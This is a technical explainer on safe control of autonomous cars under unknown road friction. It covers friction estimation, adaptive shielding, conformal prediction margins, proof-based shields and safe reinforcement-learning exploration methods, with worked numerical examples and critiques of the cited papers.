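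Even in racing, friction can't always be identified from driving data. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (2026) compares predictions based on data from two surfaces, with friction coefficients (μ) of 0.5 and 1.1. The two predictions differed by less than 2 cm on some sections of the track. A predictor that used both sets of data was also less able to distinguish the surfaces when the car was on the slippery one, because the high-friction data still fitted fairly well there. Mistaking a slippery surface for a high-friction one is the more dangerous error when a car is braking.

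### Estimating friction from slip and force

Slip is the relative difference between a wheel's rolling speed and the car's speed. As slip increases, the tyre force rises to a peak, and this peak divided by the load is the friction coefficient μ. Some methods try to predict the peak from the slope of the force-slip curve at low slip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* notes that this slope is noisy and doesn't always correlate with friction.

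A common alternative is a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's motion from a model and corrects its estimates using sensor readings. If the filter also estimates μ, sensor noise can make that estimate drift when slip is low. The same paper tested eight such filters on a simulated car that crossed patches of different friction. Four updated μ continuously, with average errors between 0.26 and 0.29. The other four ignored the tyre model when slip was too small to distinguish from noise, which reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.14.

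The first four filters also gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. A range of one standard deviation around each estimate should have contained the true value about 68 per cent of the time, but it did so only 8 to 38 per cent of the time. A braking filter therefore can't treat the lower end of such a range as a safe value.

The paper's own method, FrictionMap, analyses a recorded drive. It keeps only moments when slip exceeded 0.15 and the tyres were probably at their limit. It takes the five highest friction values from each 20 m of road, then fits a Gaussian process to them to estimate μ along the whole route. Its average error was 0.050 on a simulated route that included deliberate hard braking and sharp steering. According to the paper, ordinary driving would probably give worse results. Because the method needs a complete recording, it can help only on later trips or in other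 cars.

An error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient μ can still cause a collision. If the filter uses a μ of 0.30 and the true value is 0.25, a car travelling at the permitted 17.2 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle, hits it at 7.0 m/s even under full braking.

Oeltjen and colleagues estimate the friction coefficient μ without a tyre model. Their one-tenth-scale racing car compares its commanded motion with measurements from an accelerometer and a laser scanner, and a mismatch indicates slip. They estimate μ as the largest acceleration observed without slip, divided by g. On two test surfaces with different friction, the estimates closely matched reference measurements. The method needs no training data, but the car must reach the friction limit before the method can identify it.

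### Cameras, weather data and other vehicles

Machine learning may be able to detect slippery roads without the car having to brake hard. In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) used about 30 hours of data from an electric car, mainly from mild driving on public roads. Their classifier used measurements such as wheel speed and acceleration over four seconds of cruising. It correctly classified 98 per cent of the samples from dry or damp roads and 92 per cent of those from snow or ice. Of the samples it labelled as having good grip, 7.5 per cent came from snow or ice.

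These figures may be too favourable. The samples overlapped in time, and the team split them at random into training and test data, so nearly identical samples could appear in both. The study also excluded wet roads, slush and transitions between surfaces. The system smooths its results to keep them stable, which delays detection by about 3 s, or about 60 m of travel at 20 m/s.

Cameras can classify a road surface before the car reaches it. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combined images from roadside cameras in New York State with weather data. Its model distinguished six conditions, including wet, dry and snow, and was correct 81.5 per cent of the time on images from cameras not used in training. Each class covers a range of friction values, so a cautious filter has to use the lowest μ in that range.

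Some public data include friction values. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) uses a Finnish service that reports values from 0.09 to 0.82. The paper also warns that a thin layer of ice can be harder to detect than deep snow. A road-weather report might therefore miss the most dangerous patch of road.

Other vehicles can supply more local information. The data in *Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) record the position and speed of about 5 to 10 per cent of vehicles, every 1 to 5 seconds. At that coverage, a road with 60 vehicles an hour would have one connected vehicle every 10 to 20 minutes. Gentle braking shows only that μ is at least some low value, but a measurement from a car that has to brake hard can help every connected car behind it.

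A report of ice is a good reason to lower the assumed μ. Raising μ because nobody has reported ice is risky, since the absence of a report may only mean that nobody has braked hard.

### A shield that refits its model

A controller doesn't always need to know the value of μ. Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* describes a neural network trained on past drives, including some on an icy test track, and on 200,000 trajectories from a physics model. The network drove a car at the limits of friction about as well as a physics-based controller, without explicit information about the friction. The researchers stressed that it did not perform well in conditions it had not experienced.

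Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, apply a similar idea to shielding. Their model is a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of learned functions:

ŝₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ bᵢ gᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)

The basis functions gᵢ are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes with different hidden parameters. During operation they stay fixed, and the agent adjusts only the weights bᵢ. It finds them by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors over recent transitions:

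Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Σᵢ bᵢ gᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

This is fast because it only requires inverting a small matrix, with one row and column per basis function. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it can adapt without retraining.

For example, a car's model might combine two basis functions, one that predicts braking on dry road with a μ of 0.8 and one that predicts braking on ice with a μ of 0.1. If the car brakes at 0.9 m/s², both functions predict the same change in speed, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Full braking on a road with a μ of 0.3 makes the predictions differ, and the fit then gives weights of 0.29 for dry road and 0.71 for ice. Like the other methods, least squares therefore has difficulty estimating friction from gentle driving.

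The mixture can still be wrong for other actions. If the controller requests 2 m/s² on that road, the real car accelerates at 2 m/s², but the weighted sum predicts 1.3. More basis functions can reduce these errors if the training data cover the relevant conditions.

The shield uses the fitted model as follows:

1. Measure the distance to the nearest hazard. If no single action could cause a violation from there, let the policy act.
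2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate.
4. Calculate a safety score, which is the predicted clearance minus a margin for prediction error.
5. Choose at random among the highest-scoring actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, choose the action with the highest score.

The score is

SafetyScore(a) = ν(ŝₜ₊₁, Êₜ₊₁) − 2LΓₜ

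Here ν measures clearance and is positive when the state is safe, Ê is the predicted position of the hazards, and L limits how fast ν can change. Γ is the possible prediction error, which counts twice because the positions of both the robot and the hazards may be wrong.

When Γ is 0.2 m and L is 1, two actions with predicted clearances of 1.0 m and 0.3 m score 0.6 and −0.1, so only the first passes. If Γ grows to 0.6 m, both scores are negative. The shield still chooses the first action but can no longer certify it as safe.

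Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, so for a fast car the measure ν would have to include the stopping distance. Because stopping distance depends on the friction coefficient μ, the safety score would then depend on μ again, either through an explicit value or through a prediction of the entire stop.

### How conformal prediction sets the margin

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into an interval with a stated coverage rate. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, the basic method sorts t past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

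⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 past errors and a δ of 2 per cent, this is the 99th, or second-largest, error. With fewer than 49 past errors, the position lies beyond the end of the list, and the method can't give a finite interval.

The method requires the model's past and future errors to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The model can be inaccurate and its errors don't have to follow a Gaussian distribution, but a change from asphalt to ice breaks the exchangeability assumption because errors on asphalt don't represent those on ice.

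Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each prediction. They replace the fixed δ by a working level δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + k(δ − missₜ)

missₜ is 1 if the last interval failed to contain the result and 0 otherwise, and k sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next interval wider, while a success raises the level slightly. The fraction of misses approaches δ in the long run for any sequence of data.

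The approach to δ can be slow. If δ₁ = δ, the fraction of misses over T steps can differ from δ by at most

(max(δ, 1 − δ) + k) / (kT)

With δ = 0.02 and k = 0.01, this is 99/T, so every interval could miss for the first 100 steps without violating the guarantee. The bound guarantees a miss rate within 2 percentage points of the target only after 4,950 steps, which is more than eight minutes at ten steps per second.

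### The first seconds on a new surface

Intervals can have good long-run average coverage and still miss at every step on ice. Over 1,000 steps of 0.1 s each, 98 per cent coverage allows 20 misses, so every interval could miss during 2 s of braking on ice and coverage for the trip could still reach 98 per cent. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also notes that the long-run bound doesn't describe coverage at a single time step.

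With the values above, three misses in a row lower the working level from 0.02 to below zero, and the interval becomes infinite. This takes only 0.3 s if the car is braking hard. But a car that cruises onto ice may make no prediction errors, because it needs hardly any grip. The margin then stays as small as it was on asphalt until the car needs to brake.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead can stop in 25.5 m if the friction coefficient μ is 0.8. On ice, it hits the obstacle at 18.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from the start. Widening the margin after the first few errors does not help, because the car was already going too fast when it reached the ice.

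In the control runs of *Neural Barriers* (2026), conformal intervals reached their target coverage only after about 1,000 samples, or 10 s. The paper proposes training the first model with enough data beforehand, which works if the data resemble the first road. If they don't, a car at 20 m/s travels 200 m during a 10 s adjustment.

Gibbs and Candès later bounded coverage over shorter periods in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), assuming that the probability of a miss changes smoothly with the interval's setting. This coverage is still averaged over several steps, but a collision can happen in a single step. Other methods detect a change and recalibrate, but *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) observes that they don't enforce the long-run guarantee on every possible sequence.

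The designer can also start with a large margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that is most conservative at the beginning, when it has the least data. Its guarantee bounds the fraction of prediction errors that fall outside the margin. The bound includes a term that shrinks over time, and the guarantee assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead uses early tasks to calibrate the filter for later ones. It doesn't certify that its fallback policy is safe.

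In Kwon and colleagues' method, the shield collects calibration data and uses no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of every episode. The hidden parameters stay fixed for the rest of the episode. This suits a robot that encounters a new surface once per episode, but not a car that crosses ice halfway through a trip.

### What adaptive shielding achieved

Kwon and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots, Point and Car, with four tasks each. The robot had to reach a target among obstacles in Goal, press a button in Button, move an object in Push, and follow a circular path inside a boundary in Circle. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew multipliers for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. They ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and either from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. In the Circle test, the damping multiplier came only from the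 upper range because low values made the simulator unstable. The other three tasks had two extra hazards in testing.

Each method had three training runs of 2 million steps, each with a different random seed, and every trained policy ran for 100 test episodes. The cost limit was zero, and the target miss rate for conformal prediction was 2 per cent. The competing algorithms received the true hidden parameters, while the new method had to infer the dynamics.

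The method also adds a bounded penalty to the training objective to discourage the policy from concentrating on actions with high expected cost. The table compares RCPO, the base CMDP algorithm, with RCPO plus both the penalty and the shield. The returns (total rewards) and cost rates are from the end of training, with 50 candidate actions per decision. The trigger rate is the share of steps in which the first distance check fails and the full check runs.

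| Task | Return: RCPO → shielded | Cost rate: RCPO → shielded | Trigger rate | Seconds per episode: RCPO → shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 16.35 → 14.37 | 2.50% → 2.34% | 15.5% | 3.81 → 4.32 |
| Point, Button | 8.97 → 7.34 | 1.69% → 1.58% | 29.1% | 4.14 → 5.60 |
| Point, Push | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.63% → 0.53% | 7.5% | 3.48 → 5.03 |
| Point, Circle | 30.78 → 28.24 | 2.47% → 1.87% | 7.3% | 2.49 → 2.61 |
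| Car, Goal | 15.64 → 13.23 | 2.23% → 2.65% | 18.1% | 3.94 → 5.05 |
| Car, Button | 5.74 → 4.88 | 1.89% → 1.52% | 27.5% | 4.18 → 5.63 |
| Car, Push | −0.09 → 0.00 | 0.60% → 0.50% | 25.7% | 4.72 → 6.54 |
| Car, Circle | 11.83 → 11.08 | 1.58% → 1.49% | 7.3% | 2.58 → 3.04 |

The cost rate fell in seven of the eight tasks, and the return fell in six. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute.

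The safety improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. Kwon and colleagues also tried 5, 10 and 20 candidate actions. Across all four settings and eight tasks, the shielded method had a lower cost rate than RCPO in 19 of 32 comparisons, but with 20 candidates it did so in only two of the eight tasks. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the three seeds. The team found no consistent effect of the number of candidates, which they attribute mainly to large prediction errors.

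The largest improvement came with another base algorithm, PPO-Lag. For the Point robot in the Circle task, both additions together reduced its cost rate from 13.38 per cent to between 2.03 and 4.25 per cent. But the training penalty alone reduced it to 2.15 per cent at the same penalty weight, so this result is weak evidence about the shield's value.

The paper reports returns and cost rates for the test with unfamiliar parameters only as plots. In those plots, the combined method balanced return and cost well in all the tasks. Two competing algorithms also kept costs low but had lower returns. The function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true parameters. This is good evidence that the weights capture the relevant changes in these simulated robots, though the robots' ordinary movements may reveal more about those changes than gentle driving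 does.

### A bound that depends on having a safe action

The theory behind the shield gives a limit on the average fraction of steps with a violation. Let δ be the probability that the prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε the fraction of steps in which no action passes the check. When an action passes, a violation has probability at most δ. When none passes, the proof assumes the worst, a violation with certainty. The average is therefore at most

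(1 − ε)δ + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ)

With a δ of 2 per cent and an ε of 5 per cent, the limit is 6.9 per cent. At ten steps per second, that would allow an unsafe step about every 1.4 s. This may be acceptable if an unsafe step only means that the robot enters a marked hazard zone, but not if it means a collision.

The theorem doesn't provide a value for ε, so the designer has to measure it or show that a safe action always exists. If ε is 1, the limit is 100 per cent. The theorem also assumes that each prediction error stays within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ, but adaptive conformal prediction guarantees this rate only as a long-run average. The limit applies to an infinitely long run, so the 100 steps without a margin don't affect it.

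Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the structure of the cost function, that their method needs data collected beforehand, and that they tested it only in simulation. They also warn of false confidence if the data cover extreme conditions poorly.

### Shields proved in advance

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose safety does not depend on a good initial estimate. Before operation, an expert writes a model with unknown quantities and a shield that depends on bounds for them, then proves that the shield is safe for every value within those bounds. During operation, the system only has to insert the current bounds into the shield's formula.

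One of their examples is a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. A commanded acceleration u produces the real acceleration

θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high is an upper bound on φ, the train can count on a braking rate of

θ_low B − φ_high

The shield uses this rate in the same stopping-distance check as the braking car's filter.

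For a train at 20 m/s with a B of 1 m/s², initial bounds of 0.5 for θ_low and 0.1 for φ_high guarantee a deceleration of only 0.4 m/s², so the train needs 500 m to stop. If measurements later improve the bounds to 0.8 and 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 0.75 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 267 m. Tighter bounds can only make the shield more permissive, so they never turn a state it classified as safe into an unsafe one.

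The system must also tighten the bounds correctly. Feng and colleagues provide a language for writing inference rules, and the expert has to prove that each rule is sound. To estimate θ, one rule compares two noisy acceleration measurements ω₁ and ω₂ taken under different commands u₁ and u₂:

(ω₂ − ω₁) / (u₂ − u₁)

If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s² and the commands differ by 1 m/s², the estimate of θ has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the commands differ by only 0.1 m/s², the standard deviation rises to 0.7, which makes the estimate almost useless. Averaging many measurements can reduce this noise, so gentle braking alone can still give a good estimate of θ eventually.

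The train's rule works because its model is linear, so the response to gentle braking also determines the response to full braking. A car's tyre isn't linear at its limit, so a stop at 3 m/s² shows only that μ is at least 0.31, minus an allowance for measurement error. A designer who used the train's rule for the car could prove the shield correct, and the car could still crash, because the proof would be about the wrong model.

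The framework can also handle conditions that change along the route. In another example, the slope of the track is unknown, but its worst value is known and it can change only at a limited rate per metre. A measurement therefore bounds the slope tightly nearby and more loosely farther away. The shield accounts for these changing bounds over the entire stopping distance. Before any measurement, it uses the worst value.

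A similar rule for friction would need a limit on how quickly μ can fall. If a stop shows that μ is at least 0.5, and μ can fall by at most 0.01 per metre, the car can rely on only 0.2 after 30 m. But μ can fall from 0.8 to 0.1 within a metre at the edge of an icy bridge. With a limit that allows for this, the measurement becomes useless almost immediately, and the shield has to assume ice again.

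### Acting on a poor estimate

The initial friction estimate matters most before the car has useful data. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) starts its online estimate at a μ of 1.0, with the simulated car moving at 12.44 m/s. At that friction, the car could stop in 7.9 m, but on a road with a μ of 0.3 it would need 26.3 m. A braking filter that relied on the initial value would be unsafe there until the estimate improved.

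| Method | Behaviour while the estimate is poor | Guarantee during that time |
|---|---|---|
| Friction estimate without a safe lower bound | Relies on the starting value | None |
| Surface classifier of Hariharan and colleagues | May keep reporting the old surface for about 3 s | None |
| Adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues | Uses no conformal margin for the first 100 steps | None for those steps, only a limit on the long-run average |
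| Filter in *When World Models Lie* | Uses its largest margin at the start | A limit on the fraction of large prediction errors, which is weak for short runs |
| Shield of Feng and colleagues | Uses the worst value the expert allowed | Safety with a stated probability, if the model and its initial bounds are correct |

Feng and colleagues' shield offers the strongest protection at the start, but it can hold the car to the same low speed as a fixed worst-case filter until the car gathers evidence. A designer can combine the approaches by giving the policy the best estimate and the filter only the proven lower bound. Suppose the car has 50 m clear and the best estimate of μ is 0.6, but braking has shown only that μ is at least 0.3. The policy may then plan for 24.3 m/s, but the filter will hold the car to 17.2 m/s.

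## Learning the model on the real system without breaking the constraint

A better estimate of μ helps only if the equation that uses it is right. If the equation leaves something out, such as the loss of grip at high speed on a wet road, the designer can instead learn the whole function f* from driving data. But the real car has to collect those data, and every policy it tries must stay within the cost budget while the model is still incomplete. This problem is called safe exploration.

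### Growing the set of permitted policies

Most methods for safe exploration follow the same loop:

1. Start with a policy known to be safe and an uncertainty set F of possible models.
2. Permit every policy that stays within budget under all the models in F.
3. Run one permitted policy for an episode and record what happens.
4. Remove the models that the new data contradict from F.
5. Return to step 2.

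If C_f(π) is the expected cost of policy π when f is the true model, the rule in step 2 is

max over f in F of C_f(π) ≤ B

Because F only shrinks, a permitted policy stays permitted, and other policies join it as the worst remaining model becomes less severe.

Suppose the braking car always has 50 m of clear road. Its designer knows that μ is at least 0.1 and falls by at most 0.02 for each additional m/s of speed. The true value is 0.5 at every speed. In each round, the car makes one full stop from the highest permitted speed and measures μ exactly. Above that speed, it assumes that μ falls by the full 0.02 for each additional m/s.

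| Full stops so far | Highest speed tested | Lowest μ at the new limit | New speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.10 | 9.9 m/s |
| 1 | 9.9 m/s | 0.34 | 18.1 m/s |
| 2 | 18.1 m/s | 0.44 | 20.9 m/s |
| 3 | 20.9 m/s | 0.48 | 21.8 m/s |
| 4 | 21.8 m/s | 0.49 | 22.0 m/s |

The limit approaches 22.1 m/s, the true safe speed, and every speed the car tries along the way is safe if its assumptions hold. But the assumptions can be wrong. In the puddles HPWizard describes, μ falls by about 0.04 per m/s between 50 and 90 km/h, twice as fast as this designer allows.

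The loop also depends on the car braking hard. A car that only maximises progress would brake from 9.9 m/s at about 1 m/s², because a harder stop would leave it short of the obstacle. Such gentle stops would never show that μ is above 0.1, so the limit would stay at 9.9 m/s. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that common exploration rules have this weakness. They are designed to find reward, but safe learning also needs data that enlarge the set of permitted policies.

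### When safe steps don't lead to the best policy

Even a learner that explores well may never find the best policy. Suppose a car has to drive past a stack of tyres. The learner has a safe route on the left, but the route on the right is also safe and is shorter. If the designer lets the learner adjust only the steering, every gradual change from the left route to the right one passes through policies that hit the tyres, so the learner can't reach the shorter route through safe policies alone.

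If the learner can also adjust the speed, it can connect the two routes through a series of safe policies. It can shorten the left-hand route until the car stops before the tyres, turn the steering to the right while the car still stops early, and then let the car drive further on that side. The policies in the middle never reach the goal, so a learner that accepts only changes that raise the reward would not follow this series.

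The reachable set consists of the policies connected to the starting policy by a continuous chain of safe policies. A safety margin can remove more policies from this set than it directly excludes. If the only chain to some policies passes through others that barely meet the budget, even a small margin breaks the chain and makes those policies unreachable. A learner may still find a policy outside the reachable set if its model generalises well, for example because the car steers equally well in both directions, but the theorem discussed below doesn't guarantee this.

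### Checking every sampled model

Finding the worst model in F is usually too hard to do exactly. SBSRL, the method that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces, replaces this search with a finite number of sampled models. Each sample is a complete function that predicts the next state from every state and action. The method draws M of them from a Gaussian process that represents the designer's knowledge before learning, then works as follows:

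1. Clip each sampled model so that it stays inside the Gaussian process's current uncertainty band.
2. Consider only policies with C_f(π) ≤ B − margin for every sampled model f.
3. Among these, keep the policies whose predicted path passes through enough uncertainty.
4. Run the remaining policy with the highest predicted reward, then update the band with the new data.
5. When no policy passes step 3, drop that requirement and return the permitted policy with the highest predicted reward.

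The safety argument requires only one of the M samples to be close to the true function. If that sample predicts a cost of at most B − margin, and the margin covers the error in that prediction, the true cost is at most B. We don't need to know which sample is close, because the policy must meet the B − margin limit under all of them. Clipping keeps the close sample close as long as the true function lies inside the band, because moving a prediction from outside the band to its edge can only bring it nearer to the truth.

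In step 3, the method sums the model's standard deviation σ(x, a) along the path that the average model predicts, and requires the total to reach a threshold. Many other methods instead add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the designer has to choose its weight. If the bonus is too large, the agent visits uncertain places that don't matter for the task. With a threshold, the agent can pursue reward freely whenever its preferred policy already provides enough information.

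### How many samples the guarantee needs

If each sample has a probability p of being close enough, the chance that all M samples miss is (1 − p)^M. To keep this below δ, the designer needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), 299 samples are sufficient if one sampled model in 100 is close enough. If only one in 10,000 is, the number rises to 29,956.

The paper gives a lower limit on p that the designer can use when the true value is unknown:

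p = exp(−n(q²/2 + φ(τ)))

Here n is the number of state variables, and τ is the tolerance, the largest error that still counts as close. The number q limits how far the true function may differ from the prior prediction, measured in a norm that also penalises rough functions. The term exp(−φ(τ)) is the probability that a random sample stays within τ of the prior prediction everywhere.

Because n multiplies the whole exponent, the number of samples grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose this limit gives each sample a one-in-ten chance of being close in any single variable. The chance of being close in all of them is one in 10,000 with four variables and one in ten million with seven, which requires about 30 million samples.

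### How large the margin has to be

The margin has to cover the difference in expected cost between the close sample and the real system. At each step, their predictions of the next state differ by at most τ√n. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w blurs this difference, so the expected future cost changes by at most a fraction τ√n/σ_w of the largest possible total. Over an episode of K steps with a cost of at most c_max per step, that total is K c_max. Adding up the changes over all K steps gives

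margin = τ √n K² c_max / σ_w

With 4 state variables, 50 steps, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the margin is 50,000 times the tolerance. A margin of 1 requires a tolerance of 0.00002. If one state variable is speed in m/s, the close sample then has to predict it to within 0.02 mm/s at every state and action. A tolerance of 0.001 would give a margin of 50, the highest cost an episode can have.

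The margin cannot exceed the starting policy's slack, because a larger margin would rule that policy out and leave the agent with no policy it could safely run. In this example, a slack of 1 under every initial model requires a tolerance below 0.00002.

A smaller margin requires a smaller tolerance, which makes close samples rarer, so more samples are needed. Doubling the episode length quadruples the margin. Less noise also increases the margin, even though it makes the system easier to predict, because the proof relies on noise to smooth out sudden changes in cost, such as the jump when a car can no longer stop in time.

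The paper calls its sample count a conservative, worst-case figure and reports that far fewer samples work in practice. Its experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. By the formula, 30 samples give 95 per cent confidence only if nearly one sample in ten is close enough.

### What the two theorems promise

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy SBSRL runs has an expected cost within budget. One δ covers the chance that no sample is close to the true function, and the other covers the chance that the true function leaves the band. With a δ of 0.05, the confidence is 90 per cent for all episodes together, so it doesn't fall as learning continues. But the theorem limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can still go over budget.

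The theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise of constant size, a correct kernel and a known bound q. It also requires a policy that stays within budget, with some slack, under every model the designer initially considers possible. For a car on an unknown road, this policy could be to always drive as if on ice.

The optimality theorem adds two assumptions, about how smooth the functions are and how quickly data reduce uncertainty. Under these assumptions, learning stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the reachable set. Every policy in this set, and every policy on the chain leading to it, must have a true cost below the budget B by more than ε plus the margin.

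The proof is by contradiction. Suppose learning has stopped and a policy in the reachable set is still forbidden. The chain from the starting policy to this one must cross from permitted to forbidden policies somewhere. The first forbidden policy after the crossing behaves almost exactly like the permitted one before it. When learning stops, the model accurately predicts the cost of every permitted policy, so it accurately predicts the cost of this forbidden one too. The forbidden policy's true cost is well within budget, so it should have passed the check. Without a chain, there is no crossing and the argument fails.

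To reach this conclusion, the total uncertainty along every permitted path must fall below

εσ_w / (2 g_max K β)

where g_max is the larger of the maximum reward and maximum cost per step, and β sets the width of the band. With the same 50 steps and noise of 0.1, an ε of 1, a g_max of 1 and a β of 2, the threshold is 0.0005 for the whole episode, or 0.00001 per step. If a designer had to learn each prediction separately by averaging noisy measurements, this would take 100 million measurements per state and action. A smooth kernel shares information between states, but the requirement is still very strict. In the experiments, the team chose the threshold by trial.

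### Pendulum, cart and pole, and race car

The first experiments compared SBSRL with a version that checked the budget only under the average prediction. Both had to swing a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart upright. The constraint put a budget of 6 on the pendulum's angular speed and a budget of 1.5 on the cart's distance from the centre. Training began with some recorded data for the cart and none for the pendulum.

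Over five runs per task, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. The version that relied on the average prediction exceeded the budget in both tasks. This is good evidence that checking several models prevents violations that a single best guess would not, at least on small systems.

The main experiments departed from the theory by using a new random prediction at every step, which is faster than keeping each sampled function for the whole episode. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theory also had no violations. A third version, which used new functions after each episode, had small violations on the cart. The reported average and spread are consistent with one run out of five exceeding the budget by 0.13, or about 8 per cent.

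The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. A controller sent commands 60 times a second. Because commands and measurements were delayed, each observation also included recent history, which brought it to 45 dimensions. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres.

Gaussian processes are too slow for this much data, so the team used an ensemble of five neural networks. They first collected 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, on the real car with a safe but suboptimal policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment with three random seeds. SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout. The version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs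 during learning.

The two versions differ when, for example, the five networks predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22 and the budget is 15. The average is 12, which is within the budget, but SBSRL would reject the policy because one network predicts 22.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that neither theorem guarantees the safety of the ensemble version. Both theorems require a known probability that a sample is close to the truth, which nobody has for a trained neural network. Even if the networks were independent samples, five would give 95 per cent confidence only if at least 45 per cent of such networks were close enough. As with any ensemble, all five can also be wrong in the same way. The evidence of safety for the race car is therefore the cost measured in three runs, which gives little information about rare crashes.

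The ensemble version stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task from five different sets of initial networks. In a further test on the cart and pole, five networks were enough to prevent violations. Larger ensembles kept the cost further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

### Exploring before earning reward

ActSafe separates learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and runs the permitted policy expected to encounter the most model uncertainty. It then maximises reward over the set of permitted policies, which exploration has enlarged.

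As and colleagues add policies to the set by comparing them with policies already in it. A new policy π joins if some permitted policy π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ B

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D(π, π′) bounds how much the cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. D depends on the difference between the two policies' actions, and its main term grows with the square of the episode length, as SBSRL's margin does. If an episode has 50 steps, the noise is 0.1, the maximum cost is 1 per step and the dynamics change by at most one unit per unit of action, a difference of 0.00004 in every action uses up a slack of 1, so the set grows in tiny steps under the formal rule.

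The theory guarantees safety during learning and a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. It requires a set of safe starting policies, for example from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics and cost can change. For large problems, including control from camera images, As and colleagues use a practical variant with neural networks and report significantly fewer violations than with competing methods on standard benchmarks.

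ActSafe performs poorly during the first stage because the agent earns reward only by accident. The designer also has to decide how long this stage lasts. In a comparison by SBSRL's developers, two of whom also developed ActSafe, SBSRL found a good policy on the pendulum faster than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

### Handing control to a prior policy

SOOPER, introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), needs a cautious prior policy that can take over at any moment. This policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.

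For example, suppose the budget is 10, the agent has accumulated a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. The agent may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5, but not one of 7.

To avoid searching for the worst model, SOOPER predicts the future with the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. In the theory, the weight of this penalty is

c̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n)β/σ_w

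where c̄ is the larger of the maximum cost and a bound on the kernel. With a c̄ of 1, a γ of 0.99, 4 state variables, a β of 2 and noise of 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at one step then adds almost 6 to the predicted cost, so with a poor model the prior policy takes over very early.

The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to keep control whenever it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore while it works on the task, which removes the need for a separate exploration stage.

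Handing over during an episode lets the agent test part of a policy that it couldn't yet run from start to finish. In the tyre example, the car could start towards the right-hand route and hand over to the prior policy while that policy can still stop it. The theory therefore compares SOOPER with the best safe policy overall, without requiring a chain of safe policies leading to it. It also bounds the total reward lost over all episodes, while the theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL cover only the final policy.

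The theory assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. A prior policy that is safe only because it always drives slowly may not meet this condition. If the agent hands over control at 20 m/s, the prior policy has to brake at least as safely as the best policy would, even though it would never have reached that speed on its own.

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with incorrect dynamics on five simulated tasks, then continued learning with the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also did. On a real race car similar to the one in the SBSRL experiment, SOOPER started with a prior policy from a physics simulator and roughly doubled that policy's reward over five runs, while its average cost stayed within budget.

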